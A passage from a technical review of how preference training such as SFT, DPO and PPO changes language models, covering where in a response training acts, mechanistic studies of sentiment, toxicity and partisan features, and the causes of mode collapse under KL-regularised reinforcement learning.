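Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the pattern to how predictable a response becomes once it has begun. After "I cannot fulfill", a pretrained model gives the rest of a refusal high probability. In SFT, the push on a target token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is one minus the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.9 and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at late tokens are small under both SFT and DPO if the pretrained model gives each late token a probability close to 1. Their proof applies to the start of training and does not cover PPO.

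Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. An average of 0.5 can include many nearly certain tokens, but it falls well short of the theorem's condition. They present this result as support for a weaker version of their claim.

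Their account and Young's agree about a stock refusal, which is predictable and harmless from its first words. They differ where the pretrained model spreads its probability over several equally harmless wordings. SFT would still make the wording in its training examples more likely, while reinforcement learning on a harm score would on average favour none of them.

Bach and colleagues propose that late positions are undertrained because the training signal weakens along the response. As evidence, they count "base-favored" tokens, which are more likely under the pretrained model than under the trained one. Harmful contexts had more of them than ordinary ones, 45 against 30 at early positions and 35 against 25 at later ones. But base-favored tokens are a poor sign of unfinished learning, because probabilities sum to one and any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less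 likely. Most of the tokens counted were punctuation, formatting and common words.

One experiment shows that the policy can change at late positions when the training data requires it. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 safety examples, some of which return to a refusal partway through a response. The KL at later positions rose substantially, while the model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This rules out a fixed barrier to late learning, but it is consistent with all three explanations, because the new examples require changes to late tokens, contain words that are unlikely under the pretrained model, and supply training that was missing before.

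### Changes later in the response

DPO can have a large effect well past the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression over three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that introduces the training examples in stages.

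Young also applies the zero-gradient result to DPO, but the cancellation relies on responses sampled from the current policy. DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, and its loss lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, including tokens that come after the response's harmfulness is already determined. These reductions need not average to zero, so DPO can change late tokens even when they make no difference to the outcome.

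Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces a more scattered pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained on mathematics, one with GRPO and one with DAPO, a related method used here without a KL penalty and with a looser upper clip. The team measured the change at each position with Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed log 2. On competition problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the GRPO model and more than 83% for the DAPO model. On average it was highest at the start, with a small rise near the end, but in individual responses large changes appeared at irregular points throughout. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, and these were spread throughout the response.

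The team then swapped tokens between the models to test whether the few changed positions mattered. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed it. The covariance formula may explain why the changed positions are scattered through the response. A mathematical solution can go wrong at almost any step, so its correctness is often still undecided, and the gradient still nonzero, long after the opening.

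## What changes inside the network?

Comparing two models' next-token probabilities shows where in a response training changed the policy, but not which computations changed. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at a single position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

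Because these components only add to the stream, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to a particular next token and compare the contributions before and after training.

### A GPT-2 that pans films

Curt Tigges demonstrated the main tools in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models. He started with a small, twelve-layer GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews, and trained it to write negative reviews using PPO with a KL penalty. The reward was the probability that a sentiment classifier gave to the label "negative", so the training involved no human comparisons of responses. The prompts were the first four words of real reviews.

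The analysis uses one prompt, "This movie was really". The source model continues with "good" and the PPO model with "bad". To measure the change, Tigges used the logit difference, which equals the log-odds of one word against the other:

$$\ell_{\text{bad}} - \ell_{\text{good}} = \log\frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})}$$

The logit difference between "bad" and "good" was −0.09 in the source model, which makes "bad" 0.91 times as likely as "good". After PPO it was 2.02, which makes "bad" 7.5 times as likely. The measure ignores every other word, so it would not have changed if training had moved probability from both words to "awful" in equal proportion. The pair is a reasonable proxy on this prompt because the PPO model had higher logits for many negative words.

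### From layer to layer

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if it ended there. The two models' logit differences were identical through layers 0 to 9, then separated slightly in the middle of layer 10 and much more in layer 11.

Direct logit attribution divides the final logit difference among the components. If o_c is what component c adds to the stream at the last position, u_w is the output matrix's vector for word w, and s is the scale used in the final normalisation, then, apart from a constant,

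$$\ell_{\text{bad}} - \ell_{\text{good}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c o_c\cdot(u_{\text{bad}} - u_{\text{good}})$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. By this measure, layer 10's MLP had by far the largest influence and layer 11 added little. This MLP probably also caused the jump that the logit lens showed at layer 11, because the stream entering layer 11 already includes the MLP's output. Heads 4 and 9 in layer 10 (L10H4 and L10H9) and heads in layer 11 also contributed differently in the two models.

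Attribution can't show what caused a contribution. If a head adds 0.1 to the logit difference directly, and its output also leads the MLP to add 1.4, attribution assigns 0.1 to the head and 1.4 to the MLP, even though the MLP would not have added 1.4 without the head. Tigges suspected that heads L10H4 and L10H9 set off the changes in layer 10's MLP and in layer 11.

### Copying activations between the models

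Activation patching tests such a hypothesis by intervening. Researchers save the activations from one run, copy some of them into another, and see how the output changes. Usually both runs use the same model with different prompts. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, for instance, paired sentences such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The EleutherAI post keeps the prompt fixed and copies activations from the PPO model into the source model. If d is the logit difference, the score for a patch is

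$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{source}}}{d_{\text{PPO}} - d_{\text{source}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the PPO model's full preference for "bad". A patched difference of 0.96 would score 0.5.

Patching the residual stream made the answer more negative only at the last word's position, at the input to layer 11. When Tigges patched the heads one by one, the largest effects came from layer 11, especially L11H10. But a layer 11 activation saved from the PPO model also reflects what layer 10 did, so the large effect of L11H10 could mean that PPO changed this head or that the head passes on an earlier change. When Tigges patched L10H4 and L10H9 together, the source model's answer switched from "good" to "bad".

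### How strong is the case for the two heads?

The switch from "good" to "bad" is a weak test because the source model was almost undecided. Its logit difference was −0.09 and the PPO model's was 2.02, so a patch that closes about 4% of the gap between them is enough for "bad" to overtake "good". Tigges acknowledges that the patches did not recover the trained model's full behaviour. The post does not report patching random pairs of heads as a control, which would have shown how unusual such a switch is.

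Part of the localisation also follows from how the model was trained. TRLX, the software used for PPO, trains only the last two layers by default, so layers 0 to 9 were identical in both models. The residual stream entering every layer up to and including layer 10 was therefore identical too, and patching it there could have no effect. At the input to layer 11, changes at earlier words can reach the answer only through that layer's attention heads, while a change at the last word feeds directly into the prediction. The experiment gives evidence about how the change is divided within the two trainable layers, for one prompt and one pair of words, but no evidence that RLHF generally acts late in a network.

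The post's summary appears to contain two slips. It lists L10H4 and L11H9 as the important heads, but the experiment patched L10H4 and L10H9. It also gives the prompt's last word as "very" instead of "really".

The route from the two heads through the MLP also remains a hypothesis. A direct test would patch both heads while holding the MLP's output at its original value, and measure how much of the effect disappears. Tigges and colleagues used a similar control in their sentiment study, freezing the attention patterns while patching other activations. The EleutherAI post was meant to demonstrate the tools, and it lists more prompts and longer responses among the next steps.

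### Do the activations encode the feedback?

Patching can locate a change without showing what the model has learned about the reward. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this by comparing a trained model's activations with the feedback it had received. They used PPO to train three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive film reviews. They based the reward on VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The reward was the sum of these ratings in a text, divided by five and capped at 10 in either direction. Every word had a known value, so the researchers could check whether ranking words by the model's activations gave the same order.

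The researchers took activations from the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, mostly deep ones, and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They then compared sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as the implicit reward for "awful". They trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads activations, to predict these signed distances and compared its predictions with the word list.

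| Model | Kendall's tau | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.04 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.09 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.02 | 76% | 84% |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.09 means about 55% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This result, for Pythia-160m, was the only statistically significant one. The probe for GPT-Neo gave "precious" a value of −0.81, but its value in the list is 2.7.

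The signs look better, but the researchers had built them into the probe's training targets. A correct sign shows that the activations separate positive words from negative ones, which models without RLHF can already do. The baseline was a probe with random weights, whereas a probe trained on the same model before PPO would have shown how much of the separation PPO added. Marks and colleagues also report probes with accuracies of 99.8% or more, but these only distinguished positive from negative feedback, in models trained with DPO.

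The researchers got more direct evidence by setting to zero the features that GPT-4 judged to be related to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. The features therefore contribute to the rewarded behaviour in two of the models, though most of the reward doesn't depend on them. The probe was more accurate for words that the trained model writes often, which makes sense because PPO trains only on the policy's own responses.

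### Pathways after training on mathematics

Larger models have too many connections to patch one at a time. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used an approximation called edge attribution patching. (They are a separate group from the Zhang team that developed SARM.) An edge is the path from one component's output, O, to a later component's input, H. The method estimates how the loss L would change without that edge:

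$$\Delta L \approx -\,\nabla_H L\cdot O$$

If the product of the gradient and the output is 0.06, removing the edge should lower the loss by about 0.06. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every edge. These estimates are less reliable than deleting each edge and measuring the loss, because the loss may not change linearly as the edge's contribution shrinks to zero.

The study compares four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters. Each pair consists of a model before and after further training on mathematics, using PPO for one pair, GRPO for two and DPO for one. The researchers kept only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, with solutions of similar length, and measured the loss on the first part of each model's own solution. They then calculated three statistics from the edge estimates. Activation intensity is their average absolute size,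 entropy measures how widely the sizes are spread over the bins of a histogram, and kurtosis is high when a few edges are extreme. The table gives the results for the PPO pair, which is built on Mistral-7B, on the longest solutions tested.

| Question set | Change in intensity | Entropy, before and after PPO | Kurtosis, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +13% | 0.05 to 0.32 | 285 to 220 |
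| College Math | +16% | 0.27 to 0.34 | 254 to 222 |
| GSM8K | +20% | 0.17 to 0.27 | 316 to 218 |

Intensity rose for this pair in all twelve combinations of question set and solution length. Entropy rose in seven of the twelve, and on College Math only with the longest solutions. The GRPO pairs mostly changed in the same direction as the PPO pair. After DPO, kurtosis fell as well, but intensity showed no clear trend.

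Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that PPO and GRPO activate underused pathways because the model trains on many different solutions of its own, while DPO trains on a more fixed set. They may be right, but each method was applied to a different starting model with different data, so the comparison can't isolate the algorithm's effect. The name "activation intensity" is also slightly misleading, because the measure is the product of an activation and a gradient and can rise when the loss becomes more sensitive to an unchanged activation. The entropies are so low that at least 70% of the edges must fall into a single histogram bin, so the entropy figures mostly describe a minority of strong edges.

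The PPO run also differs from typical RLHF because its reward came from a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution, not from a model of general human preferences. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can change how strongly a model uses its internal connections, but they don't show what those connections compute.

### Suppressed features that remain

When training makes a kind of output rare, the parts of the network that produced it may have disappeared or may only be less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to write less toxic text, and its average toxicity score on prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

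Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector k, which determines when it activates, and a value vector v, which it then adds to the residual stream x:

$$\text{output} = \text{GELU}(x\cdot k)\,v$$

The GELU function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If x·k is 1, the neuron adds 0.84 times its value vector, v. If earlier layers change x so that x·k becomes −1, the neuron adds −0.16 times v, even though k and v haven't changed.

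Lee and colleagues identified neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words. DPO left the weights of these neurons almost unchanged, and weights throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons became less active, because small changes in many earlier neurons had shifted the residual stream. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.02 along some direction, the change adds only 0.002 to the stream, but a thousand such changes add 2. Nearly unchanged weights can therefore change behaviour a lot, and high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that training was superficial.

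The lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity after DPO. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), researchers set these neurons in the pretrained models to the activations they had after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network. Lee and colleagues' finding that the toxic weights persist still stands, but their account of how the model avoids toxic text is incomplete.

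In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) found a similar result for PPO. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive text, the weights that promote negative sentiment stayed almost unchanged.

### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for the same kind of persistence in a larger model and a more complicated trait by comparing the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version. Meta trained the Instruct version with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, without reinforcement learning, so the results concern preference training in general and not PPO.

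In earlier work, Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. At layer 18, the probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93% of the time. Tam later gave the pretrained and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, most of them political, and measured their activations along this direction. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the pretrained model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model, a range less than a quarter as wide. The models also wrote differently when completing a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes. The pretrained model wrote in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the Instruct model described it from outside and listed its positions.

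Five features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets were linked to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were occasionally active in the pretrained model, but none was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. Across the prompts, 244 different features were active in the Instruct model, compared with 706 in the pretrained model. When Tam strengthened features for partisan rhetoric, the pretrained model's text became partisan, but the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the output.

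The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for that mechanism. The probe was fitted to the Instruct model alone, and Tam accepts that the pretrained model's scores on it can't be read as partisan leanings. A narrower range along this one direction could partly reflect a difference in how the two models represent the prompts. Style seems to have some influence, since Tam found that the feature contributing most to the Instruct model's scores was one for formal, numbered text.

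The probe's success on the tweets is evidence that the partisan representation survives, because it shows that the Instruct model still distinguishes the parties. Tam also argues for this on the grounds that strengthening a feature moves the partisan score by the same amount in both models. That doesn't support the claim, because adding a fixed vector to any activations changes their projection onto a fixed direction by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned. In Tam's earlier work, pushing activations along the whole partisan direction also changed the Instruct model's political stance, so the representation can still affect the output. Training seems to have weakened this connection for certain features under ordinary conditions.

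### Redirected or removed?

The KL-penalised objective gives some reason to expect old features to survive. Under the optimal policy, anything the reference model could write remains possible, however unlikely. The reward also depends only on the text, so once a feature has stopped affecting the output, erasing it does not increase the reward. Changing its weights could also alter other behaviour and so increase the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues likewise suspect that the KL term in DPO's objective explains why the changes they found were small and spread across many layers.

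RLHF changes the model itself rather than adding a detachable layer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Redirecting a feature means changing weights that other computations also use, so it can have side effects. Zheng and colleagues' Chinese model did worse on exams after PPO, which may be an example, although lower scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to elicit.

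*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey by Naseem (2026), makes a stronger version of the redirection claim. It states that comparisons of models before and after RLHF show changes mainly in components for starting a response and for style, while the circuits for core knowledge and reasoning stay largely the same. The only study it cites for this is the sentiment paper by Tigges and colleagues, which examines pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models and doesn't compare models before and after RLHF. Naseem may have confused that paper with Curt Tigges's EleutherAI post, which does compare two such models but tests one adjective in a film review and doesn't examine knowledge or reasoning.

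The sentiment paper supports the more modest point that pretrained models already have features which sentiment training could use. On film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, removing a single direction from its activations cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers also traced how GPT-2 small completes simple film reviews and found nine attention heads that account for much of this behaviour. One of them, L10H4, is also one of the two heads that Tigges patched in the PPO study.

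We would expect this overlap if PPO had adjusted an existing sentiment head, but it could easily be a coincidence. Two of the twelve heads in layer 10 are among the nine, so a random pair from that layer would include at least one of those two 32% of the time. The tasks also differ, since the nine heads mostly read sentiment words earlier in the prompt and "This movie was really" contains none.

For narrow traits such as sentiment and toxicity in small models, the evidence favours redirection over removal, though much of it comes from studies of DPO. There is much less evidence that reasoning circuits stay the same. Zhang, Hao and colleagues found that training changed the strength of edges active when models solved mathematical problems, even on questions the models could already answer before training. Those changes could still come from stronger use of existing circuits, and testing this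 would require tracing the same circuit in the model before and after training.

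## Why do the outputs become less varied?

RLHF makes high-scoring responses more likely, so other responses must become rarer. Users have often noticed a stronger effect, where a trained model gives almost the same answer every time or responds to quite different prompts with the same kind of text. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. They have disagreed since 2022 about how much of it comes from reinforcement learning.

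### "Are bugs real?"

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a writer using the name janus asked text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, whether bugs are real. The model kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token of that reply a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3 gave many different answers. When janus changed words in the middle of text-davinci-002's reply, the model usually still produced the same ending. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original model gave 42 a slightly higher probability than other numbers, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher one.

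Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose the model gives its favourite word 99% and a sensible alternative 0.99%, while 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the favourite still has 94%. At 1.9 it has 41%, but the unsuitable tokens now have 55% and the sensible alternative only 4%. This matches what janus saw. The outputs changed little at 1.4, and at 1.9 the model gave the same stock reply until it broke down into nonsense.

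The post originally blamed RLHF for mode collapse in text-davinci-002, but janus added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply to the post, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The best-known examples of mode collapse are therefore evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

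The reply also includes tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It showed no preference for 97, and across four prompts asking for a random number, the models without RLHF did not consistently have higher entropy. In another of janus's examples, the narrator of a story kept leaving early, but an older GPT-3 model without RLHF also wrote this in six of ten attempts.

### Every story ends in a wedding

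In a comment on the reply, the writer Gwern objected that entropy may be the wrong thing to measure. Gwern gave the example of a model trained with reinforcement learning whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each next word and still reach the same ending, much as a chess grandmaster can beat a weak player with many different moves.

The entropy H of a response y can be split into two parts, where c is the content and the rest is the choice of wording:

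$$H(y) = H(c) + H(y \mid c)$$

The entropy of a model's outputs measures variation in wording as well as in content. If one model chooses among eight story endings with equal probability and has one way of writing each, and another always ends with a wedding but has eight equally likely ways of describing it, both have an entropy of log 8, or 2.08 nats. Readers would find only the second repetitive. Asking a model for a random number avoids this problem because a number has hardly any wording to vary, but for the same reason it can't show whether the model's stories are alike.

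The KL penalty restrains this kind of collapse only weakly, despite the argument in the reply that it should keep the policy's entropy close to the base model's. If 1% of the reference model's stories end in a wedding, a policy that writes only those stories, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. A reward model that gives happy endings slightly higher scores could easily offset that.

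Gwern suggested comparing whole responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The person who replied had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it put similar completions far apart. Gwern also had the impression from using the models that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than text-davinci-002's, but this was not a controlled comparison.

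### Sixteen summaries of one post

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how varied whole responses were from models they had fine-tuned themselves. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's work, then trained the resulting SFT model with PPO at a β of 0.05. For comparison, they also applied best-of-16 to the SFT model. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the SFT and PPO models at a temperature of 1.

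They used three measures of diversity:

- **Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. EAD divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the number expected from a random draw of the same size, so that long texts don't score lower just for repeating common words. If 1,000 word pairs were possible, 1,000 random draws would produce about 632 different ones, and texts with 316 would score 0.5. Kirk and colleagues average the scores for n from 1 to 5.
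- **Sentence-BERT diversity** measures variety of meaning. A network turns each text into an embedding, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs.
- **NLI diversity** measures logical variety. A natural language inference (NLI) model judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it.

Each measure can be applied in two ways. If O_i is the set of summaries of post i, and D is the measure,

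$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{\text{one summary from each } O_i\}\big)$$

Suppose a model writes a suitable summary of each post, but writes the same one every time it is given that post. It has almost no per-input diversity and plenty of across-input diversity. For summaries, that might matter little. Low across-input diversity is more worrying, because it means that the model writes similar text for different posts.

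After PPO, outputs for the same input varied much less in wording and meaning, and outputs for different inputs varied slightly less. The reward model alone does not explain the slight drop across different inputs, because best-of-16 uses the same reward model and its outputs across inputs varied at least as much in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. Logical diversity showed no clear difference, either for the same input or across inputs.

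Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models from Meta, and reported exact figures. Each cell gives the SFT model's figure first and the PPO model's second.

| Measure | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input wording (EAD) | 0.81, 0.15 | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.79, 0.07 |
| Per-input meaning | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.48, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.06 |
| Per-input logic (NLI) | 0.26, −1.08 | 0.12, −1.00 | 0.06, −1.54 |
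| Across-input wording (EAD) | 0.86, 0.69 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Across-input meaning | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Across-input logic (NLI) | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.32, 0.32 |

Sixteen identical copies of a summary would score about 0.06 for wording, so the largest PPO model was writing nearly the same summary every time. Because the summaries were almost copies, logical diversity per input also fell, unlike in the LLaMA models. But at this size, no measure shows a loss of diversity across inputs. Kirk and colleagues call their across-input result the first rigorous demonstration of mode collapse from RLHF, but the evidence for reduced variety is much stronger for outputs to the same prompt than for outputs to different prompts.

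The results are also limited to summaries. In early tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that the measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

Researchers tried to recover the lost variety by strengthening the KL penalty, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher coefficients lowered per-input diversity further, and the summaries generally got worse, even though a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the varied SFT model.

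### What the objective favours

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect optimiser would reduce variety, because the best policy under the usual objective puts most of its probability on a few responses. That policy's odds of one response over another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first response's reward minus the second's.

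If two responses were equally likely before training, their relative likelihood afterwards depends, for a given coefficient, only on the gap between their rewards. The table shows how many times as likely the higher-reward response is as the other one at each of the four coefficients Kirk and colleagues tried.

| KL coefficient β | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
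| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that labelers would choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 means 62%. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy turns the slight preference into odds of seven to one and the moderate one into near certainty. Gaps this small can also come from errors in the reward model.

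When two outputs get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the SFT model writes one good summary a hundred times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too, for every value of the KL penalty coefficient β. This matters most for RLVR, where all correct answers usually earn a reward of 1. Training then removes wrong answers but doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

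When a rarer response has the higher reward, β determines whether the optimal policy prefers it or the more common one. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good responses whose rewards are 0.75 and 1 and whose log-probabilities under the reference model are −4.05 and −5.95. The optimal policy makes them equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value it prefers the more common response, and below it the one with the higher reward. In a simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. A single β can make these two responses equally likely, but it generally can't do so for thousands of good responses at once.

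A KL penalty in either direction can lead to a concentrated or varied optimal policy, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model, although the two directions lead to different optimal policies. Many researchers had blamed the direction of the usual penalty, reverse KL, which is measured from the policy to the reference. Reverse KL is known for concentrating on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL, measured from the reference to the policy, is known for covering every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these reputations come from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either kind.

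### Is the penalty a cause or a cure?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the same formula for the optimal policy to show that every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability afterwards, but the remaining probability can be negligible. In the earlier example with three possible summaries, where the SFT model writes A 60% of the time and A scores two points below C, the optimal policy at a β of 0.05 would write A about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts.

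*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. It says the penalty only partly counteracts this and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that an outcome is rewarded less as the policy produces it more often, and the final probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. *SAGE*, a method for RLVR, is based on the opposite concern, that the penalty can concentrate learning on ways of reasoning that already dominate.

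Both can be right because they involve different kinds of reward. A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so as the penalty for departing from the reference model weakens, small differences in score increasingly determine which responses the model produces. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all correct answers get the same reward, and the penalty preserves any imbalance among them in the reference model.

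### Raising the reward of rare answers

If the target is the problem, changing the rewards can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch it takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold τ and picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every response y above the threshold then gets a new reward:

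$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Responses below the threshold keep their old reward. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and both have a reward of 1. At a β of 0.05, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.05 × log 10, or 0.115. The optimal policy then gives both answers the same probability, whereas the ordinary objective would keep the ratio at ten to one.

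The bonus has two drawbacks. First, differences in quality above the threshold no longer count, so training favors an excellent answer no more than an adequate one. Second, subtracting the usual KL penalty from the new reward leaves r(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y), which no longer includes the reference probability of y. The policy therefore gets no extra penalty for text that is very unlikely under the reference model, provided the text scores above the threshold. This is risky with a learned reward, since reward models tend to be least accurate on such text.

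In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often.

The collapse in the ordinary runs is stronger than the theory predicts. Because 1 and 2 had equal rewards, the optimal policy would have kept both, at the starting model's odds. Yet some runs settled on 2, which the starting model was less likely to produce than 1. Something in training besides the objective must have contributed, most likely chance differences in early samples that later updates reinforced.

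TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suggested a cause of this kind in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They proposed calculating the advantage differently, so that a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed distance from its starting point. In their experiments beyond the simplest setting, the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear whether training would settle.

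MARA's benefits were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after GRPO and 3.9 after RLOO. It gave 4.1 after MARA with reverse KL and 4.6 after MARA with forward KL (standard errors were about 0.25). Neither version of MARA beat GRPO on variety of meaning. A reward model not used in training scored the MARA answers highest, so there was no sign that the policy was getting reward by producing strange text.

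### When a stronger penalty reduced variety

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a higher KL coefficient (β) lowered diversity, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. At a β of 1, half a point of reward changes the odds between two summaries by a factor of only 1.6, so the optimal policy should be nearly as varied as the SFT model. At a β of 0.01, it should almost always write the top-scoring summary.

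A stronger penalty means more variety, with one exception. In the three-summary example, the entropy is 0.90 nats for the SFT model, 1.09 for the optimal policy at a β of 1 and 0.21 at a β of 0.25. Mild optimisation increases variety there by moving probability away from a common but mediocre response. Strengthening the penalty beyond that point reduces variety again, but only to the SFT model's level. This can't account for Kirk and colleagues' result, because their SFT model was far more varied than their PPO policy.

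The policies in that experiment were therefore probably far from their optima. Two details of the PPO training could have caused this. Kirk and colleagues normalised the advantages, which amplifies noise when a policy has little left to gain, as is the case under a strong penalty. They also started the value function from random weights, so its early predictions were poor, and a larger β gave it a larger penalty term to predict. Repeating the sweep with several seeds and recording each run's final KL would help to test these explanations.

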